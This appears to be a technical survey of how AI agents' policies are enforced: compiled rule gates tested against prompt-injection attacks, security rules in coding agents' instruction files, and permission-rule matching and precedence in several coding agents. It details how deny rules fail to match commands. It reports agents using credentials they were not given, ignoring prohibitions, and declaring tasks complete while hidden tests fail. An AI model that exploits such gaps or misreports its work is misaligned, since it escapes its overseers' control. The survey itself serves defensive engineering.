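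Replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in such conversations, so it didn't flag the cabin rule. It is even less help with rules that are too weak, since these refuse too few calls to be flagged. In a travel test, the written policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so an attacker's event went into the calendar.

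Sometimes a policy sentence has no single correct translation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 ambiguities and gaps in the airline and retail policies. For instance, the airline policy doesn't make clear whether a basic economy customer may upgrade and then change flights like other customers. When the benchmark's maintainers revised its tasks, they gave two of them opposite answers to this question and left the policy unchanged. A translator has to pick one reading, and the rule will look equally precise either way.

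### Violations prevented and work blocked

In the main test, a small open model, gemma-4-26B, played both the agent and the customer. The gate cut the share of the agent's changes that broke a reference rule from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Task completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the shop. Neither difference is statistically significant for a single attempt. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the airline violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, but that agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

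The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. Without the gate, the airline figure is 66.3% if the agent needs a fresh "yes" from the customer for every change, but 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

The measured rate also depends on which clauses the reference rules include. An audit found two retail clauses that the reference rules didn't properly cover. Adding them raised the retail rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because NOMOS had no rule for either clause. The model proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy, so the gate doesn't enforce the remaining sections.

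A gate can't enforce some clauses, because they require an action instead of restricting one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system that handles such clauses for in-car agents. One of its rules requires closing any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on.

Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with hidden attacks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote one for each group of tasks.

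| Tasks | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. The gate's rules block links and recipients that the user didn't name. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to take the link from the colleague's message, which is also where an attacker would put one.

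### What counts as a correct translation

Two other projects define correctness differently. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) generates Rego, while *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) generates Cedar and checks it with a solver.

| System | Standard of correctness | Who wrote the reference answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | The agent's changes break no reference rule. | The researchers, by hand | 97.4% of airline changes, 93.1% of retail changes |
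| Prose2Policy | The rule passes its tests. | Prose2Policy itself | 82.2% for requests to allow, 98.9% for requests to refuse |
| AutoCedar | The policy allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy. | A program, from the researchers' specifications | 89.0% of 200 policies |

Prose2Policy uses a model to extract the parts of each sentence, such as who may do what to which resource, and then write a rule from them. Of 485 sentences, it accepted 389 as clear policies and produced 371 rules that compiled. It also generates tests from the same extracted parts. If a policy allows refunds up to $500 and the model reads this as $5,000, a test of a $4,000 refund will pass because the rule and the test share the wrong limit. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to generate tests independently. The 98.9% pass rate on requests that should be denied is also less impressive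 than it looks, because the generated rules deny by default and a rule that never matched any request would pass all of these tests.

AutoCedar settles what the requirements mean before the policy is written. A model breaks them into small conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each one. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and the solver checks it against both limits. In one example, a musician lets her band and her producer download tracks, except those under embargo. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule, the solver found a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

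When the same model wrote Cedar directly, it matched the reference in 66.0% of cases, so the extra steps help a good deal. But in 19 cases the solver certified a policy that differed from the reference. Each time, the solver's check was correct but the limits it checked against were wrong, and in 17 of the 19 the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denies. The English requirements were unusually explicit because a language model wrote them from the same specifications as the reference policies, so real documents would probably cause more such errors.

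A measure that counts only blocked actions can give a useless policy a perfect score. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) replayed recorded runs of a medical agent through generated Cedar rules. In ordinary tasks with the original tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as broad coverage of the written policy. They didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a ban on all changes would have scored the same. They warn that developers may switch off protections that are too narrow.

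### Repairs that pass the tests

A tool that repairs broken policies also has to infer what their authors meant. RegoMender, the repair system built by Zhang and colleagues, produced repairs that compiled for 82.9% of the 1,159 defects in RegoBench and passed the tests for 77.9%. The best other method passed the tests for 64.5%. RegoMender's success rate fell from 94.0% on easy defects to 54.8% on hard ones.

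Passing the existing tests doesn't show that a repair has restored the intent. Suppose the shop's file has one rule against refunds above an employee's limit and another against refunds by employees with no limit on record. The second rule contains a syntax error, so the file doesn't compile. A repair tool could delete that rule. The file would then compile and pass the tests for $400 and $900, but John, who has no limit on record, could again refund any amount.

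RegoMender's success rate drops slightly, to 76.0%, when counting only the repairs that the language-model judge also accepted. But that judge could compare repairs with the developers' own fixes, and a team with a newly broken policy has no correct version to use for comparison.

### Source sentences, tests and reviewers

Keeping the source sentence with each rule makes review easier and lets a team find the rules to revisit when a sentence changes. It wouldn't have exposed the cabin mistake, because AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 looks right next to "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the clause that shows the problem is elsewhere in the policy. A reviewer should therefore see every policy clause that concerns the same tool.

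The system in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), a successor to Text2NGAC, translates each rule back into English and uses a language model to check whether the source sentence states it. On 714 sentences, the check flagged 10.5% for human review and caught 26 of the 31 translation errors. Checks of the rules' structure had found only 11 of 120 planted errors in which a rule covered more than its sentence. The only source text the model gets is the sentence itself and the two before it, so it would probably have approved the cabin rule.

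Errors can also enter after this check. Habib and colleagues exported their rules to an engine that can't evaluate conditions, and 98 of 715 permissions became unconditional. They recommend a stricter export that leaves those permissions out, so the engine denies them unless the application checks the condition itself.

Generated tests are most useful when somebody other than the translator decides the expected answers. For example, a model could propose the case of a basic economy customer who wants to upgrade and keep the same flights. A person who knows the policy but hasn't seen the rule could then decide whether to allow the upgrade.

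The evidence for human review is limited. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the conditions. In one study, 14 participants compared its policies with directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But the researchers told them which request to consider, whereas someone reviewing a real policy has to think of the dangerous request first.

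Reviewers should check the vocabulary especially carefully, because later checks rely on it. If the musician's app records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download her album, and the solver won't detect the error. If a policy sentence is ambiguous, someone with authority over the policy has to choose a meaning and rewrite the sentence, as Cao recommends for benchmarks. Otherwise, the next translation may use a different meaning.

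## Security rules in coding agents' instruction files

Developers who use coding agents often write their security rules as prose instead of translating them into formal rules. The prose goes in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the model's context when a session starts. A developer who writes "never commit secrets" there gets no warning if nothing enforces the rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many such rules Claude Code could enforce with its existing controls.

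### Written rules and built-in controls

Yan collected 481 CLAUDE.md files from public GitHub repositories in August 2026. A program split them into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 segments that contained a rule word such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled 870 of these segments as security rules, meaning that ignoring them could cause a security or privacy harm. It labelled 144 of the 870 (16.6%) as rules that a developer could also apply through Claude Code's own settings, without writing any code.

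A control matches a rule only if it covers all of it, including the action, its target, any condition and who has to approve. It doesn't match if it would also block many safe actions. Permission rules and sandbox settings can count as matches, but hooks can't, because most are scripts that a developer has to write.

| Rule in the file | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not run rails credentials" | Yes | A deny rule can block the command. |
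| "Commit and push only when asked" | Yes | An ask rule can hold the command for approval. |
| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | No | No built-in control reads what is in a commit. |
| "Delete the team only after all members have shut down" | No | The harness can't see whether they have shut down. |

The first and third rules both protect secrets and look alike in the file, but only the first names a command that a permission rule can match. The third depends on the contents of the files the agent commits, and permission rules match only things like commands, paths and web domains. To enforce the third rule, a team would have to add a separate program that scans commits for secrets.

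To check the model's work, two security practitioners each labelled the same 180 segments without seeing the other's answers or the model's. The sample had 60 segments from each of the model's three groups (no security rule, a rule without a match, a rule with a match), and Yan weighted the results by the size of each group. Both practitioners considered 115 of the segments to be security rules, and they agreed on whether a control matched in 111 of those (kappa = 0.89). After they settled their disagreements by a strict standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%).

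Two corrections explain the drop from 16.6%. The practitioners accepted only 35% of the model's matches, which would leave about 50 of the 144. They also recognised security rules that the model had missed, and the study's error rates imply a total of about 1,160 rules instead of 870. One practitioner had first accepted any control that could target the right command or path, and that looser standard gave 14.3%. Yan therefore reports a range of about 4 to 16%.

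The strict standard is debatable in places. Yan accepts an ask rule for "commit and push only when asked" but not for an instruction that allows publishing a package only when cutting a release. In both cases the harness would stop and prompt for approval, and the person answering would probably know whether the condition held. Counting an approval prompt as good enough would raise the figure above 4.4%.

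The figures also cover only the rules that the program picked up. A practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, of which the program had caught 63 (66.3%). It missed rules written as flat statements, rules split across headings, and rules with words that weren't on its list. We don't know whether the missed rules have controls at the same rate. The sample also leans towards small, recent projects, and 58% of the repositories had no GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. When Yan ran the model on a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, it found matches for 25.1% of the security rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

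A team may still enforce a rule that has no match, using a hook or checks that run after each commit. A match shows that a control exists, but Yan didn't check whether anyone had switched it on. A rule's wording gives little indication of whether it has a match. By the model's count, 23% of rules with "never" had one, compared with 25% of rules with "always". Yan suggests that agents show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

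### The case for prose

Many of the unmatched rules are in prose because no fixed pattern can express them. A permission rule on the command that deletes a team can block every deletion, allow every deletion, or ask every time, but it can't check whether the team's members have shut down. A model that has followed the work may have that information. Other rules depend on the meaning of text, such as a ban on putting personal data in logs. When Yan had the model sort the 870 rules by what enforcement would take, it classified about half as checkable with extra code and another 21% as needing open-ended judgment. Nobody validated this sorting, but it suggests that tools such as NOMOS could convert many of the rules and would leave a sizeable share unconverted.

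Prose can also change what an agent does. Yan cites a review in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents follow their instruction files in real projects. They took 621 versions of instruction files, wrote scripts to test individual instructions, and ran the scripts on 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Compliance varied with the agent and the kind of instruction. The scripts could test only instructions that leave a trace in the committed files, so they could not test a ban on running some command.

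*Harness-IF* (2026) tested how well 12 models in coding agents follow rules. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of them. All 12 did worse on rules that went against their default behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Many security rules probably go against default behaviour, since they restrain an agent that is trying to finish a task.

Even 86% is low for a security control. A model that followed a rule 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have about a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) of following it ten times in a row. Real occasions are unlikely to be independent, and the split Voria and colleagues found suggests that models follow some rules nearly every time and others hardly ever. A developer can't tell from reading the file which rules a model will follow.

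Small changes in a rule's wording can greatly affect how often an agent follows it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested one harmless rule, which required a particular comment at the top of every Python function the agent wrote or changed. Across four ways of writing the rule, compliance ranged from 64% to 78% with Claude Opus 5 and from 17% to 72% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

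Agents comply least with rules that tell them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on tasks in open-source projects that restrict contributions from AI. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it over. One reason is that they opened the file with the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. But quoting the prohibition to them made little difference. Three of the four still never refused, and the fourth refused 10% of the time. This is a harder test than most security rules, because obeying meant not doing what the user had asked, whereas an agent that may not run one command can usually finish the job another way.

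### A rules file compared with a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with enforcement. Dhuri gave coding agents a 278-word rules file and placed a gate in front of a simulated online service. The gate was a filter with a list of forbidden requests and no language model. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini agent, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked on up to 20 small programming projects under three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length without checkable rules. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts, published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run, and judged the agents' behavior from logs and hidden tests that they couldn't alter.

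Three of the agents also faced situations that could lead them to cross a boundary. In some, the approved way of doing the task failed and a forbidden way was available. In others, the project contained a planted instruction or recommended an unknown software package. The rules file had one extra rule for each kind of situation.

Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. Because of an error in the run script, both conditions ran only with the gate when the boundary involved the simulated service. In those cases, only the neutral-file condition ran without the gate.

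| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | The gate blocked every request. |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | The gate blocked every request. |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | The requests reached the service, which itself refused them in 3 runs. |

The experiment therefore can't answer its main question, whether a rules file makes an agent less likely to cross a boundary that nothing enforces. The sample is too small for the difference between three attempts and two to be meaningful. OpenCode made all five attempts and accounted for six of the seven runs in the last row, so the table mostly describes one agent. The gate's perfect record was close to guaranteed, since Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and put them on its list, whereas a real team would have to anticipate them.

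A prose rule may have helped in one case. Some projects contained an access credential that the task didn't need, and the rules file prohibited using credentials the agent hadn't been given. Without the file, OpenCode used the credential in all five runs. With the file, the credential never reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to be sure that the rule made the difference.

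The file's clearest effect was to lower Codex's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule in the file required agents to make callers supply a special key for any operation that someone might repeat, such as a payment. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex demanded a key even for operations where the task hadn't mentioned one. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests failed because they didn't supply the key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

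Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, acknowledges that Codex's reading was defensible and concludes that a rules file acts as advice. The Codex result shows that this advice can have a strong effect, and that two agents can interpret the same sentence differently. A gate would treat a request the same way whichever agent sent it.

### Smells in instruction files

The clash between those two rules is an example of a known configuration smell. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) compiled six smells from 14 articles, mostly by practitioners and companies, and looked for them in 100 popular open-source projects. They detected one smell by line count, another by number of commits, and the other four with a language model. One of the researchers checked the model's detections by hand.

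| Smell | Meaning | Detected | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that other tools already enforce. | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more. | 42 | – |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks load in every session. | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other. | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its first commit. | 24 | – |
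| Blind reference | The file points to a document without explaining why to read it. | 16 | 14 |

At least one smell appeared in 91 of the files, though that figure seems to include detections that failed the manual check. Conflicting instructions were the hardest to detect, and only 57% of the model's reports were correct. In one confirmed case, a file contained two instructions that gave different folders for new components.

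None of the six is a security smell in the earlier sense. Dos Santos and colleagues found warnings about secret keys in instruction files but left them out because the problem isn't specific to agents. The six could still weaken security rules indirectly, by burying them among other text or contradicting them. The evidence that burying rules weakens them is mixed. Anthropic advises keeping files under 200 lines because agents follow longer ones less closely. But *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a file's length and structure had a negligible effect on compliance, while compliance fell as the agent wrote more code in a session.

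### How rules change and spread

Cai and colleagues examined 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with Cursor and four similar tools. Security practices accounted for 290 of the rules, or about 4%. Developers seldom changed these rules after writing them. The number of changes was 7.24% of the number of rules, compared with 39% for rules about business logic, and 61.9% of the changes to security rules were deletions.

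Those percentages represent only 21 changes, 13 of them deletions. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers give up on vague security rules and rely on other tools. The counts don't show whether anything replaced the deleted rules. A project is probably safer if a developer deletes "write secure code" after installing a security scanner, but it may be less safe if nothing replaces the rule.

When developers change a rule file because the AI made a mistake, they usually add a rule without changing the existing ones. They did so in 22 of the 32 cases that Cai and colleagues could identify. A file that grows this way can easily accumulate contradictions.

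Updating a rule seems to go along with better compliance. For 160 rules that a script could check, average compliance rose from 49% in the few commits before an update to 72% afterwards. Cai and colleagues don't claim that the updates caused the rise, since developers may have corrected the code by hand at the same time.

An instruction file can mislead coding agents if it isn't updated as the project changes. Dhuri cites an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file over the current code in about 90% of choices. Adding a sentence to the file led them to follow the code 91% of the time instead.

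Many instruction files never change. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files, 58% of which had a single commit. Their median age was four months, so some hadn't needed a change yet. They had a median of 0.4 commits per month, compared with 0.6 for the files that automate building and testing. Cai and colleagues found that 208 of the 325 rule files they studied (64%) had never changed. Among the popular projects in the smell study, the share was 24%, so well-known projects seem to maintain their files better.

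Developers also copy rules from one project to another. In a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, 38% said they start from another project's rules or a template, and 72% said they have an AI write the rules and then refine them. Madatha reports that 10.1% of the tracked files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories, and presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying. But about 80% of the roughly 30,600 tracked files were build and test automation, which developers also copy. The 3,075 duplicates could account for anywhere from none to about half of the agent files, so the 10.1% figure doesn't show how common copying is among instruction files.

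Madatha's figure for permissions is weaker still. Only 31 of the agent files, about 0.5%, declared which tools the agent may use, whereas a third of the automation files declared permissions. Madatha calls the result only indicative, because the program that searched for declarations was unreliable and a few errors would change the rate noticeably. The sample also includes CLAUDE.md and other prose files, where one wouldn't expect permission rules. Madatha works for Happiest Minds Technologies and proposes his own tool to manage these files, so he has a reason to present the problem as large.

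None of these studies followed what happens to a security rule when somebody copies it. Suppose the shop copies a CLAUDE.md file from a project whose commits all pass through a secret scanner. The shop gets the sentence "never commit secrets" without the scanner, and its developers have no sign that a scanner enforced the rule in the original project.

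## Permission rules in coding agents: matching, precedence and approval

A permission rule can stop a tool call even if the model has ignored every instruction file, but only if the harness matches the call to the rule. Coding agents differ in how they match calls to rules and in which rule takes precedence when several match, so the same rules can have different effects in different products.

### Matching a call to a rule

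In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in brackets. An asterisk stands for any further text, so `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that start with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. A space before the asterisk changes what the rule covers. Anthropic notes that `Bash(ls *)` covers only the program `ls`, which lists files, while `Bash(ls*)` also covers the program `lsof`.

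Codex compares commands word by word instead of as text. One of OpenAI's example rules covers commands that start with `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the `--repo` option comes between `pr` and `view`.

Models often join several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line and requires permission for each part, so a rule that allows `npm test` doesn't approve `npm test && git push`. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code blocks the whole line. Codex also splits simple lines, but treats a script with variables or loops as one command. OpenCode refuses to run a command that it can't analyse safely.

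If a deny rule fails to match a command it was meant to block, the remaining rules determine whether the command runs. It may then run with no sign that a ban existed, as with the shop's deny rule in Rego.

Some rules can never match. Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` as a rule but doesn't apply it to edits in that folder, so the rule has to be `Edit(docs/**)` instead. Mistral's *Admin config*, part of the manual for its coding agent Vibe, describes a similar problem. Vibe's logs show one tool as `connector_web_search.weather_search`, but rules have to use an underscore in place of the dot. An administrator who copies the name from a log gets a rule that matches no tool.

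### One rule set in two agents

Suppose the shop's developers want their coding agent to see which files the shop stores on AWS, but to do little else there. They write three rules for AWS's command-line program, in this order:

1. Deny `aws *`.
2. Allow `aws s3 ls *`, which lists stored files.
3. Ask before `aws s3 cp *`, which copies files.

| Command | Matching rules | Claude Code | OpenCode |
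|---|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls` | 1 and 2 | Deny | Allow |
| `aws s3 cp report.csv s3://shop/` | 1 and 3 | Deny | Ask |
| `aws iam list-users` | 1 | Deny | Deny |
| `npm test` | None | Ask | Allow |

Deny rules take precedence in Claude Code, so the first rule blocks every `aws` command and the other two have no effect. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so the second and third rules work as exceptions to the first, as the developers intended.

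The result in the `npm test` row depends on each tool's defaults. Claude Code's manual mode asks before running shell commands that no rule covers, unless they only read data. OpenCode runs the tests without a prompt because every agent starts with a rule that allows everything. Its documentation gives "ask" as the result when no rule matches, but in practice a rule always matches.

In Claude Code, the developers could delete the first rule. Listing files would then work and copying would need approval, but the harness would ask before running other AWS commands, or might run them without asking if they only read data. To ban those commands while allowing the listing, the developers would have to write separate deny rules or a script that checks each command.

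Claude Code permits exceptions for file paths. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` in the same deny list blocks all files ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. In the reverse order, the exception has no effect. So the order of some rules matters even where deny rules take precedence.

### Rules from several places

Harnesses usually combine rules from the organisation, the user and the project, and some also keep approvals for the current session. For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranking source, with the organisation's managed settings at the top. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges permission lists instead, so a project's file can add rules but can't remove a user's. A deny rule from any source blocks a matching call, even if the organisation allows it.

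Add-ons called mods are the one exception. On a machine without managed settings or a business login, a mod the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

Claude Code applies a downloaded project's allow rules only after the user has chosen to trust the folder, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

OpenCode adds the rules for a particular agent after the general ones, so an agent's allow rule can undo a general ban. An organisation can prevent this by writing a separate policy that can only deny, which OpenCode applies after all the other rules.

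In Google's Gemini agent, the rule with the highest priority number wins. Google ranks its built-in rules lowest, followed by those from extensions, the project and the user, with the administrator's rules highest. An administrator's allow rule would therefore override a user's ban, which can't happen in Claude Code.

Codex, like Claude Code, applies the most restrictive matching rule, but "allow" has a broader effect in Codex. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a program and everything it starts. An allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, whereas in Claude Code it only removes the prompt.

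These differences make rules hard to move between products. TanStack, an open-source project, offers a single rule format that it translates for several harnesses. If a harness can't express a rule, TanStack issues a warning and continues without it. Its documentation says that Codex and xAI's Grok Build don't enforce TanStack's list of denied commands, so the surrounding sandbox has to provide the protection.

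### Eleven agents compared

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. Most versions date from July 2026, but for Claude Code the study used a copy of the source that had circulated since March. The table covers the five agents with comparable permission rules and updates the study from the vendors' current documentation.

| Agent | Shell command that no user rule covers | Conflicting rules | Operating-system sandbox |
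|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks, unless the command only reads | Deny, then ask, then allow | Optional |
| Codex | Runs in the sandbox | Most restrictive wins | On by default |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Highest priority wins | Available |
| Mistral Vibe | Asks, unless the command only reads | Fixed order of checks | None |
| OpenCode | Runs | Last match wins | None |

The other six agents control actions in different ways. OpenHands can run its work in a container and has the model rate the risk of each action. If several checks disagree, OpenHands uses the highest rating. Hermes has no sandbox of its own but can run commands in containers or on other machines. On the user's machine, it refuses twelve kinds of destructive command even when the user has turned off approvals. Aider has an optional confirmation mode, and Mini-SWE-Agent mainly limits time and cost. OpenClaw, a personal assistant,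 passes coding work to other agents.

Pi runs every built-in tool without asking for approval. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and leave users to add their own. The warning is reasonable, but a user who adds nothing has no protection.

Barbaste and colleagues found that large projects aren't more likely to include a sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode are both large and have none, so leaving it out seems to be a choice rather than a result of limited resources.

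Defaults can change within months. In the July version of OpenCode, the agent asked before using files outside the project. According to the current documentation, it now asks only if the user adds a rule. Barbaste and colleagues also found a second OpenCode engine that denied actions by default, but version 2, as documented, starts from "allow everything". A team that relied on the July behaviour would have lost a safeguard without editing its configuration file.

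### Forbidden commands and protected resources

People who forbid a command usually want to prevent an effect, such as deleting a customer database. Let *E* be the set of all commands that have the effect and *B* the set that the list blocks. The list fully prevents the effect only if *E* ⊆ *B*. But *E* covers every program that can produce the effect and every way to write those commands in a shell. Installing software can also add commands to *E*, and the list won't block any that its rules don't already match until somebody edits them.

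Chen and Lin (2026) found in *One Goal, Many Commands* that most of 1,709 public denylists did not fully block the operations they were meant to block. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

A limit on files or network connections applies later, when the command runs. Every program has to open files through the operating system, which can check a file's location however the agent worded the command. Whoever writes the limit needs to know which files matter, but not every program that could open them.

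Claude Code's file rules fall between the two. A `Read` deny rule covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files. The user has to turn on the sandbox to cover every process that a shell command starts.

Network rules work similarly. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub by matching `curl http://github.com/ *`, which doesn't match the same address with `https`. A network filter that checks the destination would treat both addresses alike.

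Resource limits need correct settings too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a list of permitted domains for Codex that takes effect only if the user turns on a network proxy. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can reach any address, whatever the list contains.

A sandbox also can't restrict access by purpose. If an agent is allowed to connect to GitHub to download code, it may also be able to upload code over the same connection. An ask rule for `git push` is therefore still useful, and Claude Code applies it inside the sandbox too. A sandbox on a developer's machine wouldn't stop the refund agent from paying $900 either, because the payment happens on a remote service. Preventing that payment still requires a rule about the tool call.

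### What a 93% approval rate means

An ask rule needs somebody to answer. When nobody is present, Google's agent treats "ask" as "deny", while OpenCode leaves the decision to the program running it. When users are present, they approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode. Chen and Lin take this figure as a sign that users approve requests without thinking.

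Users may be approving prompts carelessly, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose 930 of 1,000 prompts are for harmless actions and 70 are for harmful ones. A careful user who approves only the 930 harmless actions has an approval rate of 93%. A careless user who rejects 7% of prompts at random has the same rate, but approves about 65 of the 70 harmful actions. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know how often they approve harmful actions.

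Still, asking users to approve requests they almost always accept is a poor use of their attention. Claude Code's auto mode sends permission requests to its classifier instead. According to Chen and Lin, these include certain commands that can run arbitrary code, even if the user has saved a rule allowing them.

Codex has a similar reviewer, which is off by default. It examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Using a classifier avoids the problem of human reviewers getting tired, but classifiers still make mistakes, as auto mode did in the comparison with Tether.

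### How one answer becomes a lasting rule

Besides "yes" and "no", most prompts offer an answer that prevents the same question from coming up again. A user might choose it to get on with the task, but it changes the configuration:

1. Claude Code wants to run `npm test` and asks for permission.
2. The user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".
3. Claude Code saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`.
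4. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, with any text after `npm test`.

The user has approved a family of commands after seeing only one. To limit surprises, Anthropic offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. But the commands that `npm test` runs can still change after approval, as with `make test`.

| Agent | What a standing approval covers | Where it applies |
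|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | Usually a command and anything after it | The repository, with no end date |
| Claude Code, file edits | Changes to files | The current session |
| OpenCode | A pattern that the tool proposes, sometimes `*` | The project, with no end date |
| Codex | Commands that start with the approved words | All the user's projects, with no end date |

Codex's version is the broadest in one respect, because it saves the approval in the user's own rules folder and "allow" means running outside the sandbox. Approving a command once in a test project can therefore exempt it from the sandbox in every other project on the machine, unless a stricter rule also matches.

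These approvals don't normally appear in a code review. Claude Code sets version control to ignore its local file, which keeps personal preferences out of the team's repository but also hides them from colleagues. Two developers can therefore share a carefully reviewed permission file and still have agents with quite different permissions. This resembles drift in cloud systems, although here the extra rules are at least written in a file.

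### Isolation, central rules, expiry and review

Isolation by the operating system seems the best first step, because it limits damage without relying on the user's attention. It can also reduce prompts, since Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking. According to a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and without it the permission rules are the only layer of protection.

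OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises teams that get too many routine approval requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff, allows connections to expected destinations and asks for approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also makes its configuration folder read-only inside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command can't edit the project's rules.

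Rules set by an administrator help when individual users shouldn't be able to weaken a restriction. In Claude Code, an administrator can make the central file the only settings source for permission rules. That should also stop saved approvals from taking effect, so users should see more prompts. In Codex, administrators can write central rules that require approval for a command or forbid it, but not rules that allow it. A mistake in a central command rule can therefore block work but can't exempt a command from the sandbox.

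However, central rules take effect only if they reach the user's machine. According to OpenAI, if Codex can't download an organisation's cloud-managed rules and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. An administrator can avoid depending on the download by installing the rules on each machine.

Mistral says its central configuration is "a distribution mechanism, not a security control", because users control the program that applies it. A mistake in one setting can also disable the others. If an administrator restricts which models people may use and misspells every name, Vibe rejects the whole central configuration, including any ban on automatic approval. It then tries the last version it received and, if that fails, uses the user's own settings.

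Temporary grants would remove approvals that people forget. Claude Code's edit approvals already end with the session, but the rule formats of Codex and OpenCode have no field for an expiry date. A team could write a small program that deletes saved rules after 30 days. A developer with 40 rules in regular use would then see about 40 extra prompts a month, or two per working day. That seems tolerable, though the developer may approve them all again. Expiry is most useful for rules that nobody uses any more, because deleting them causes no extra prompts.

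Review works best for rules that a team shares. A reviewer can read the test examples in a Codex rule file and run `codex execpolicy check` to see the decision for a particular command. Reviewers should check deletions as carefully as additions, since removing a deny rule can grant access even when no allow rule is added. In OpenCode, moving a line can also grant access.

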